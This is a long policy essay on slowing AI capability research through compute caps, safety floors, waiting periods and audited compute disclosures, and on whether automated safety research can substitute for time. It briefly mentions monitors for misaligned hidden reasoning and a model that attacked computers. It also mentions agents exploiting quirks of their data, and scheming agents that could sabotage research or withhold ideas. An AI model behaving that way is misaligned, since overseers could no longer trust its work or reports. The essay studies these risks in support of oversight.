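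A customer floor slows capability research only if serving customers does not contribute to that research. A company could sell its model to an outside firm, have the firm use it to generate training data, and then buy the data. AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on data from their customers.

A waiting period restricts which models may do capability research but doesn't change how chips are divided. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a lag, under which a company's AI research may use only models that are at least a chosen number of months old, or models no more capable than those. It also describes a freeze, under which no model above a fixed level of capability may do AI research. AI Futures Project suggests a lag of about nine months. If Tarn finished a model in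 January, customers could use it immediately, but capability research would have to use models from the previous April or earlier, or models no more capable than those.

AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring from the waiting period. Tarn's newest model could then work on safety for nine months before it worked on capabilities. Safety research would have better researchers than capability research even though its share of compute had not changed. But the exemption would also give Tarn a reason to describe capability research as safety research. AI Futures Project would drop the exemption if it proved too complicated or too easy to abuse.

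elifland and romeo consider caps about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better. If politics were no obstacle, they would combine them, because a cap slows research at once while a lag or freeze has longer-term benefits.

The table shows how Tarn might divide its chips under each rule. The figures are percentages of all its compute, except in the last column.

| Rule | Customers | Capability research | Safety research | Safety share of research compute |
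|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 45 | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 20% safety floor, customers pay | 30 | 50 | 20 | 29% |
| 20% safety floor, capability research pays | 45 | 35 | 20 | 36% |
| 15% capability cap, customers gain | 80 | 15 | 5 | 25% |
| 70% customer floor and 25% safety floor | 70 | 5 | 25 | 83% |
| Waiting period | 45 | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| All research moved to safety | 45 | 0 | 55 | 100% |

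The safety share of research compute is a poor guide to how strict a rule is. A floor met with chips that would otherwise serve customers produces a higher share than the cap, even though it leaves capability research with all its chips.

The last row shows the limiting case, in which Tarn moves all its capability research to safety. This halts capability research, but Tarn can use its best models on the problem that made the halt necessary, and its human capability researchers get new assignments instead of losing their jobs. Tarn also keeps earning money from its 45,000 customer chips. It could move those to safety research as well, but then it would have no income and could continue only until its money ran out.

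A customer floor of 100% would also halt capability research, but it would leave no chips for safety research. AI Futures Project would like safety research to continue during a pause, though it warns that this makes the pause harder to enforce, because auditors would have to distinguish safety research from capability research. This distinction matters more under a stricter rule. While Tarn uses 50% of its compute for capability research, another 2% mislabeled as safety research makes little difference, but under a full halt that 2% would be the only capability research still going on.

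Safety research done in good faith can also advance capabilities. In its modeling, AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute reserved for safety research would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% spent on capability research. The two floors formally leave 5% for capability research, so this spillover would double the effective share.

### What counts as safety research

Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes compute for experiments, training runs, the agents that support them, and generating and filtering training data. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact line matters little, as long as a company cannot use its supposedly non-capability compute to advance capabilities much.

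Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set out what a definition has to achieve. A large cut in the compute for "capabilities activities" should slow AI progress a lot, even if companies rearrange or rename their work to avoid the label. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

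The easiest way to meet these requirements is to classify everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. Westover and Sheffield use this as a baseline, then exempt several kinds of work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". The exemptions let companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and let people outside the companies use the models, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. If the narrow categories prove too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield would consider removing those exemptions.

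In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. They also worry little about activities that use very little compute, since an error there hardly changes the total. Some cases are easy to settle with these two principles, but settling others this way has considerable drawbacks.

Research becomes harder to classify with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved toward work with a fairly immediate use in safety. For example, the team investigates why models misbehaved in particular incidents and develops monitors that inspect a model's internal activity for misaligned thoughts absent from its written reasoning. Investigating why an existing model attacked someone's computers has an obvious safety purpose and seems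 a good candidate for the narrow exemption. The team also studies how training shapes what a model learns and how the model applies it in new situations. A company could use that knowledge to prevent bad behavior or to train a more capable model. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, any benefit to capabilities would make the compute used for this research count as capability compute.

Evaluations are harder to classify from the test alone. A test of how well a model can do AI research can help an auditor decide whether the company has reached the next milestone in its schedule, or help a capability team choose between two training methods. The computation may be identical, so a classifier needs to know how the company used the result. A cautious rule would count an evaluation as capability research if it guides the training of stronger models. If the rule counted all evaluations this way, safety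 testing would come out of the same limited budget as capability research, and companies might do less of it.

Classification matters most for training methods that help both safety and capability. One example is the problem Anthropic gave its agents, which was how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A solution would help people keep control of models that are smarter than they are. It would also help a lab train models on tasks that people cannot grade well, which could make the models more capable. Dean and Larsen's rule clearly counts such work as capability research, and Westover and Sheffield's preference for false positives supports the same classification.

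A strict rule would count mixed work as capability research. Work that is central to making powerful models safe would then compete with pure capability research for the same capped compute, and a company that wanted to stay in the race might cut the mixed work first. But a lenient rule may be worse. Tarn could relabel 10,000 of its 50,000 capability chips as safety research because their work helps with both, which would raise its safety share of research compute from 9% to 27% without changing any of its research. The case for a strict rule is therefore strong as long as the rule's main purpose is to slow capabilities. It is weaker for a lab that mainly wants to speed up safety research, because the rule would discourage some of the most useful work.

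AI Futures Project tries to avoid the classification problem by requiring publication. A company would have little reason to do capability research with its required safety compute, because it would pay the full cost and then share the results with all its competitors. Auditors would only need to check that the company had published the work.

If companies had to publish all their code and results, they would avoid using their production systems in safety experiments, since publication could reveal valuable secrets. The research would then be less relevant to the models people actually use. AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish all results, and all code apart from approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions case by case, but the auditors would make sure that any capability progress became public.

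The publication rule removes the private advantage from capability research without preventing the research. If a safety project accidentally discovers a much better training method, every lab gets it, including those that have made no commitments. AI Futures Project thinks it would be almost as good to keep safety compute private and have auditors confirm that the company used it for safety research and estimate how much the company could gain from any capability insights. The required share would then depend on the size of those gains. But auditors would have to make the kind of difficult judgment that the publication rule was meant to avoid.

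### From a log of jobs to an audited figure

Compute is easier to track than most other inputs to AI research. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic calling it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Dean and Larsen propose a verified compute allocation disclosure, a regular, audited report on how a company divides its compute, which takes four steps to produce.

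In the first step, logging, the company records every job that runs on its chips, along with the number of hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For each research job, it also records the code and data, any jobs or agents the job started, and the agent, if any, that started it. An auditor can use these links to trace a chain of automated work back to its origin. For a model's answers to customers, the company also records whether they were later used in training. It logs the text of a conversation only if the customer's contract allows the company to keep it.

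The second step is classification. Chips differ greatly in speed, so the company first converts chip hours into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Otherwise, a company that moved capability research to fewer but much faster chips would seem to have cut that research. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. The company also estimates idle compute, which includes spare chips, chips under repair and new chips not yet in use.

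In the third step, disclosure, the company publishes its figures, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its method, lists possible mistakes and unresolved discrepancies, and estimates the error. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen so that a project with twice as much compute is twice as likely to appear.

Such a sample will probably catch large errors but miss small ones. Suppose a tenth of the compute labeled as non-capability really went to capability research. If the 30 draws are independent, the chance that none of them lands on that compute is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If only a hundredth is mislabeled, the chance is about 74%. When a mislabeled project does appear in the sample, someone still has to recognize it from its description.

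Dean and Larsen want the company to publish the figures in documents where false statements are punishable. They would start with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later move to financial reports or disclosures required by a dedicated regulation with serious penalties. They expect the risk of liability to lead chief executives and boards to check the numbers carefully themselves.

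The fourth step is an audit, in which an independent party verifies the disclosure. The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see is used as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute hidden elsewhere. Outside estimates can help the auditor check the company's total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute five large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use for research and for running models. Some of these developers rent most of their chips from cloud companies, so the estimates include all the compute a developer uses, whoever owns it. An inventory of only a lab's own buildings could miss much of its research.

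Reported figures can be false because executives deceive the auditor, because staff hide something from the executives, or because teams under pressure to meet a target gradually choose the labels that suit them. Dean and Larsen worry most about capability work that uses uncounted compute or is labeled as something else. They suggest that each report state explicitly that the company does neither. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026), who supports preparing ways to slow AI down, sees the same weakness in limits on compute, which are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on but also seem fairly easy to game. Leicht would combine them with safety standards that companies must meet before going further and with direct limits on the speed of progress.

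Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to evade it. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error within about 6% even under that pressure. If this means 6% of all a company's compute, then capability research reported as 19% might really be 25%, which is still far below the original 64%. Under the AI Futures Project's two floors, however, the reported 5% might really be 11%, more than twice as much. An audit with this margin could therefore confirm a deep cut in capability research, but not that the research had nearly stopped.

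Anthropic has published a first version of such figures without an outside audit. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports compute allocation, how much research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. The company plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to its own risk assessment teams' and have them monitor these numbers. The compute figures cover a single week in July. A lab's division of compute can change sharply when a large training run begins or ends, so one week gives little idea of the average. Showing compliance with a schedule would require a continuous series of measurements.

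### Why a partial halt needs the same records

Lifland argues that a conditional pause also requires this accounting, except under extreme measures such as switching off the chips, where an auditor would only have to check that the lab had stopped. Under a partial halt, the chips keep running for permitted purposes, and the lab can break its promise by doing forbidden work on compute that nobody is watching. An auditor therefore needs to know what all the chips are doing, just as for a cap.

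Suppose the trigger for Tarn's pause occurs, and Tarn stops training stronger models but continues to serve customers and do safety research. To verify the pause, an auditor has to establish that none of Tarn's data centers is running a forbidden training job labeled as permitted work. An auditor would have the same task under a rule that required approval before each large training run. Even a rule that only required certain safeguards would create this task, because a lab without them would have to stop some of its work until it had them.

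A waiting period is no easier to verify. Auditors would have to check that no internal job used the restricted model for capability research, which requires separating internal jobs from customers' jobs. They would also have to check that the company was not doing the same research with a model it had released to customers or with a competitor's model.

Halting only the training runs would also let unused research progress build up. Lifland therefore wants pacing to slow research into better methods too, and verifying that requires measuring research compute as well as listing training runs. A conditional pause needs further evidence about its trigger and its safeguards, which a compute report cannot supply. But a lab that starts logging its jobs only after the trigger occurs may stop training immediately and still be unable to prove to its rivals that it has stopped.

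## How much a partial shift slows the growth of capabilities

If Tarn moves half of its capability agents to safety research, its capability research slows by much less than half, because the experiments continue. The size of the slowdown depends on how much research relies on labor and how much on compute. Ryan Greenblatt offers a simple formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

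pace of research ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The pace is how fast a lab finds better ways to build AI, and research compute is the compute it uses to run experiments. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the pace.

### Halving labor, compute or both

If Tarn halves its capability labor and keeps its experiments the same, the pace falls to 0.5^0.55, or 68%, of its previous level. Halving only the experiments leaves 73%, and halving both leaves 50%. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and thinks the one on labor could plausibly be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. With those exponents, halving only labor would leave 81% or 62% of the pace, respectively.

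The 68% figure probably overstates what Tarn would lose by moving agents. Labor in this formula means how fast researchers work, not how many there are. A team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person, so doubling the staff helps less than doubling everyone's speed. For the same reason, losing half its agents slows a lab less than having every agent work at half speed.

The formula also leaves out the growth of training runs, which Greenblatt credits with about a third of AI progress. If Tarn's training runs keep growing as planned, halving capability labor reduces overall progress only to about 79% of its former pace (two-thirds of 68%, plus one-third). That shift would give safety research 55% of Tarn's automated research labor.

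Shifting experiment chips along with the agents slows capability research more than shifting the agents alone. The last step of Tarn's schedule lowers capability research from 50% to 25% of all compute. If agents and experiments shrink together and Tarn buys no more chips, this halves the pace of capability research compared with the start.

### Whether experiments can replace researchers

In Greenblatt's formula, a lab can partly make up for missing researchers by running more experiments, and vice versa. Economists measure how easily one input can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is exactly 1 in this formula. When σ is well above 1, either input can easily replace the other. When σ is zero, each experiment needs a fixed amount of labor, and any surplus of labor or compute is useless.

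Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If labs responded by buying far more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year:

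ln(research compute ÷ researchers) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The result was a σ of 2.58, so the inputs looked like strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which counts how many experiments near the size of the best current models a lab can run. Such experiments become more expensive as models grow, even while chips get cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other.

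The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Labs rarely publish how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of their training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because it makes the number of large experiments constant across companies and years. If the first version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely.

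The effect of a promise about labor alone depends heavily on σ. With a σ of 2.58 and Greenblatt's weights, halving capability labor would slow capability research to 71% of its original pace. With a σ of zero, the result depends on which input is scarce. If agents already wait for experiment chips, Tarn could move half of the agents to safety without slowing capability research at all. If agents are the scarce input, the same move would halve the pace.

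Halving both inputs halves research effort for any value of σ, as long as doubling both would double it. This is a good reason to use a rule like Dean and Larsen's, which counts agents and experiments together.

The value of σ also affects how effective a compute cap remains as AI researchers improve. If σ is below 1, better researchers alone cannot cause runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips unless ideas become easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, a lab under a cap could use its improving AI researchers to make up for many of the missing chips.

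### Two readings of Anthropic's acceleration

More recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its earlier rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies have given it access to their models.

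The estimate of the speedup depends heavily on the method. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other labs' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could reflect a single jump with Mythos Preview and progress that otherwise continued as before, but Anthropic's unreleased models are hard to reconcile with that explanation.

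Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Cotra points out that the redactions included METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. METR considers the figure tentative and thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

If AI labor did cause most of the acceleration, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates that progress on better methods would have to be 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or roughly 4 to 9 times. Cotra thinks the current gain may be nearer 10 times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Greenblatt's constants give 5.3 times before adjusting for this. Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview had been only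 about 1.55 times, so either the gain grew very quickly or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes more of the acceleration to compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but a lab also needs compute for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, each researcher can test more ideas, so the lab has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. If labor and research compute grow by the same factor, then under Greenblatt's exponents 55% of the gain comes from labor and 45% from compute. Labor then accounts for only 44 percentage points of METR's 80%.

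Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the estimate depends on what the extra chips cost. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli assumes each additional unit of compute costs the same but concedes that this is probably false. If the cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute, Anthropic would have added fewer chips, and AI labor could account for the full 80%. The summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher who felt limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code, which supports Tadepalli's view that experiments matter.

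This dispute affects how much moving labor would slow research. Under Greenblatt's constants, a lab's research pace must rise 2.5-fold for overall progress to double. If labor alone caused that rise, labor grew 5.3-fold, and undoing its growth would reduce research to 40% of the new pace, which is where it started. If labor and research compute each grew 2.5-fold, undoing the growth in labor would reduce research only to 60% of the new pace. To return to the original pace, the lab would also have to take back the extra chips used for experiments.

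The dispute matters even more for what happens after the shift. If AI labor drives the acceleration, better models will keep speeding up research on the same number of chips, and a fixed compute cap will gradually become less effective. If each further gain also needs more experiments, the cap will limit later acceleration too. Tadepalli therefore argues that the evidence favors rules that restrict research compute. But AI is still central to Tadepalli's account, because it made the extra experiments worth running. Moving agents away from capabilities research would make some of those experiments less useful.

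The acceleration also affects when a lab should take the first step. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reallocation schedule tied to that threshold might have required a step in July, almost four months before METR published its findings.

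### How growth undoes a fixed share

Growth in a lab's total compute eventually offsets a cut in capability research's share. With a stock that doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the time this takes is:

months until the cut is offset = 6 × log₂(old share ÷ new share)

Growth in the stock offsets a cut from 50% to 40%, the first step of Tarn's schedule, after about two months. It offsets a cut to 25% after six months, a cut to 15% after about ten, and a cut to 5% after about twenty. If the stock took a year to double, each would take twice as long.

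Suppose Tarn completes its schedule by the end of an 18-month takeoff period. Its stock of chips has doubled three times, from 100,000 to 800,000. Capability research gets 25% of them, or 200,000, four times as many as it had at the start. To keep capability research at its original 50,000 chips, Tarn would have to lower capability research's share to 25% after six months, 12.5% after a year and 6.25% after 18 months.

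The cut still has an effect after growth in the chip supply has offset it. Without the schedule, Tarn would have had 400,000 capability chips after 18 months. Halving the share keeps the supply of capability chips six months behind where it would otherwise have been. A fixed share therefore delays capability research once but does not stop it from accelerating later.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) formalizes the difference between the amount of compute and its growth. It studies METR's time horizon, the length of software task at which AI agents fail half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. In the paper's model, training methods improve through experiments. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, but exponential growth in experiment compute keeps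 methods improving at a steady rate. If the growth rate of compute halves in this model, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too.

In this model, a one-time cut in a lab's share of compute slows progress only temporarily, because the remaining compute soon grows as fast as before. A lasting slowdown requires compute to grow more slowly. Westover's proposed limit would slow that growth because its base is fixed. Whitfill and colleagues illustrate how large the effect could be using OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. This slowdown would delay agents that complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033.

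The main weakness of this forecast is that it treats compute as the only input to research and so rules out runaway progress driven by AI labor. A test on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, supported one part of the forecast's model, since the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as expected. The test could not show whether AI labor will become more important.

If labor matters, better models can offset a cut even when the number of chips stays constant. By Greenblatt's formula, a lab that halves both its labor and its research compute returns to its old pace once its remaining agents become about 3.5 times as productive, a smaller gain than Cotra infers at Anthropic. A schedule meant to keep research from speeding up would therefore have to adjust for better models as well as new chips.

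### Published estimates of the delay

There are several estimates of how long these rules would delay AI progress. They do not all measure the same delay, because dangerous capabilities and the automation of jobs arrive at different times.

| Policy | Estimated effect | Method | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut research compute tenfold and hold it there | Takeoff about 6 times slower | Simulations with the AI Futures Model | 80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times slower |
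| 15% capability compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion about a year later | Estimate by Dean and Larsen | Dean and Larsen call it rough |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later; automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later | Lifland's modeling | Medians of wide distributions |
| Waiting period of 14 days throughout takeoff | The same two milestones about 2 and 4 weeks later | Lifland's modeling | Medians |
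| Six-week delay of one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later | Lifland's modeling | Median; Lifland thinks it slightly too low |

All five estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model of AI progress. An error in that model could affect several rows, so the estimates are more useful for comparing the policies than as independent evidence about any one of them.

The tenfold cut in the first row reduces experiments, agents and training runs by the same proportion. To see why takeoff becomes six times slower rather than ten, let E stand for the effective compute that has gone into the lab's best model, T for the training compute it uses each month, and S for the efficiency of its software. Each month adds T × S to E, so the growth rate of E is:

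g = T × S ÷ E

When the lab cuts T tenfold, g immediately falls tenfold, then partly recovers. Software keeps improving while E grows slowly, so S rises relative to E until both grow at the same rate. After that, progress is as fast as the improvement in software. Software improves more slowly than before because the lab has fewer agents and experiments, but the slowdown is less than tenfold.

The final slowdown depends on two numbers. Suppose the tenfold cut reduces research effort by a factor of 10^e, and b measures how quickly software improvements become harder to find. Takeoff then becomes slower by a factor of:

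N = 10^((e + b) ÷ (1 + b))

If improvements never became harder to find, b would be zero and the slowdown would equal the loss of research effort. If they became harder very quickly, N would approach 10, because the lab could no longer make up for missing chips with better software. If e is 0.6 and b is 1, N is about 6.3.

The main uncertainty in the simulations is the current speed of software progress. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of this speed by almost a factor of ten. Much of the measured progress may also come from better data, or from a few methods that help most in large training runs. If much of it comes from such methods, a lab with a tenth of the compute would lose part of their benefit, and takeoff would slow more than it does in the simulations.

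Under the AI Futures Project's two minimums for customers and safety research, Tarn's capability share would fall from 50% to 5%, also a tenfold cut. But the sixfold slowdown compares two labs that both stop adding compute, one at the full amount and one at a tenth of it. If Tarn's total stock of chips kept doubling every six months, growth would offset the cut within 20 months. To get the full sixfold slowdown, a rule would have to limit the total number of chips as well as the share used for capabilities.

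A rough calculation gives about the same delay for the 15% cap as Dean and Larsen's estimate. In their example, the company starts with 66% of its compute used for capabilities, so the cap cuts that compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, the cut sets its capability compute back about 13 months. The calculation ignores how AI researchers speed up the development of their successors, so the close match may be partly luck.

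The estimates for the 60 to 90 day waiting period probably overstate the delay. Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, but Amodei proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities.

A waiting period has a larger effect later in the takeoff. At first, a two-month-old model is almost as good at research as the newest one, so using it barely slows research. When models improve faster, a two-month-old model is much further behind. Each delay also postpones the use of that model to build the next one, so the delays accumulate. This probably explains why the waiting period could postpone the automation of white-collar work by more than the length of the wait. A cap slows progress from the first day, so elifland and romeo's combination of the two would slow both the early and the late stages.

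### Why delaying one training run achieves so little

In Lifland's modeling, delaying one pre-training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the lab's researchers and agents keep finding better methods during the wait, and the delayed run uses them from the start.

Suppose better methods make training compute ten times as effective each year, and Tarn planned a 100-day training run. If Tarn starts six weeks late, its methods will be about 30% more efficient, so the run will reach the planned level of capability in 77 days and the model will be 19 days late instead of 42.

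Other effects shorten the delay further. During the six weeks, Tarn can use the chips reserved for the run to do experiments or post-train an existing model. The first dangerous capability may also appear in a later model, whose training starts nearly on time because the research behind it never stopped.

The longer training stops while research continues, the larger the overhang of unused methods becomes. If Tarn halted large training runs for six months under the same assumptions, its methods would become about three times as efficient. The 100-day run would then take 32 days to reach the planned level, so the halt would delay the model by about 112 days, or less than four months.

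A longer halt loses a smaller fraction of its length this way, because a 100-day run can make up at most 100 days. Research would probably also slow, since the agents doing it would improve only through post-training. But the end of the halt would be more dangerous. If Tarn let the run continue for its full 100 days, the new model would have about three times the effective training compute Tarn had planned. Lifland warns of such sudden bursts of progress.

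A conditional pause that stops only training can thus delay capabilities less than a partial shift that sounds much milder. A six-week halt to pre-training delays dangerous capabilities by a few days, and a 14-day waiting period kept up throughout takeoff delays the automation of white-collar work by about four weeks. A 15% cap on capability compute might delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The cap also creates less overhang, because it slows both the discovery of methods and their use in training.

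For a pause to delay later models by its full length, Tarn would have to stop its capability experiments and agents as well as its training runs. Stopping all three for six weeks would delay later models by about six weeks, minus any time Tarn could make up with chips delivered during the halt.

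## Whether more safety labor can stand in for more time

A pause gives safety researchers more time before the next dangerous capability arrives, while shifting labor to safety adds more labor in the time they already have. Suppose Tarn keeps running its safety agents on 1,000 chips and halts capability research for six months. The pause adds 6,000 chip-months of safety work. If Tarn instead moves the agents on its 5,000 capability chips to safety, it gains 5,000 chip-months every month and matches the pause in a little over five weeks.

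This comparison treats a month of an agent's work as equally valuable whether it comes from extra time or from extra agents. That is true only if AI systems can do safety research, people can tell whether the results are right, many agents can usefully work at once, and safety research speeds up about as much as capability research. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace once AI begins to build itself, but concedes that the success of such research is very hard to measure.

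### What automated safety research has achieved

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the supervision experiment that Anthropic summarized in June. A small language model judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and a model eight times its size learned from these imperfect judgments. The agents had to find the training method that got the most out of the larger model. Their score was the performance gap recovered:

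PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 took five days to reach the 97% PGR reported in Anthropic's summary. They worked in separate closed environments but shared findings and code. The two researchers reached the 23% PGR by tuning four published methods.

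The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their own adaptation of the method was at fault, but they note that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit peculiarities of the data and models they are working with.

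Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested a wider range of problems, covering ten known failures that included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods for a small open model. Each attempt could use one chip for about 30 minutes. The agents tried to raise scores on several public benchmarks at once, and a further benchmark, hidden from them, tested whether the improvement was real.

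The top method improved the hidden score for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the people earned $150 an hour. The comparison was uneven because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

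A reallocation schedule relies on current models making their successors safer, and Chen and colleagues also tried something close to this. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

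AI systems can therefore already do safety research on failures that people know how to measure. Another version of the same paper has a more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The researchers did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which frontier models normally go through. Their check for lost abilities was also loose, since it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five.

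### Research that has no score

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research only has to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what the hypothesis predicts. In conceptual research, people have no experiment or proof to settle the question, so they can only think and argue.

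Much of alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it, because people have a good record of judging such work. Other parts are conceptual, such as identifying a danger that no model has yet shown, or deciding whether a body of evidence makes a convincing safety case. People have a much weaker record of judging conceptual work, and philosophers and forecasters of the distant future disagree for decades without settling their questions.

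Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways to check the rest. For example, agents could run thousands of debates between AI systems on questions with known answers and measure how often an uninformed judge picks the right side. They could also plant errors in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. But he leaves open how far such methods can go. A large team of untrained people would probably struggle to judge new work in string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them.

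Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are more pessimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if every agent is trying to help. Researchers can't safely test a powerful model by putting it where it could cause a catastrophe, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it shows. If they train agents on human approval, the agents' remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers miss. In most sciences a later experiment exposes such mistakes, but alignment researchers may discover them only after a company has deployed a misaligned model.

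More agents also produce more evidence that somebody has to combine. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model is not scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose the lab starts with even odds, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 against scheming, a chance of about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may count for little more than one paper, which would leave the chance at about 33%. Copies of one model share their training and many of their blind spots, so six times as many agents may produce six times as many papers but far less than six times as much evidence.

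When people cannot judge a result directly, they can ask how it was produced. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one so consistent. A reviewer who trusts a colleague's motives can accept work after a lighter check. AI agents give less reason for such trust. A scheming agent could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas, and Carlsmith finds the idea of using such agents for safety work frightening. If a lab seems headed that way, he thinks it should first look for another plan, such as restraining capabilities.

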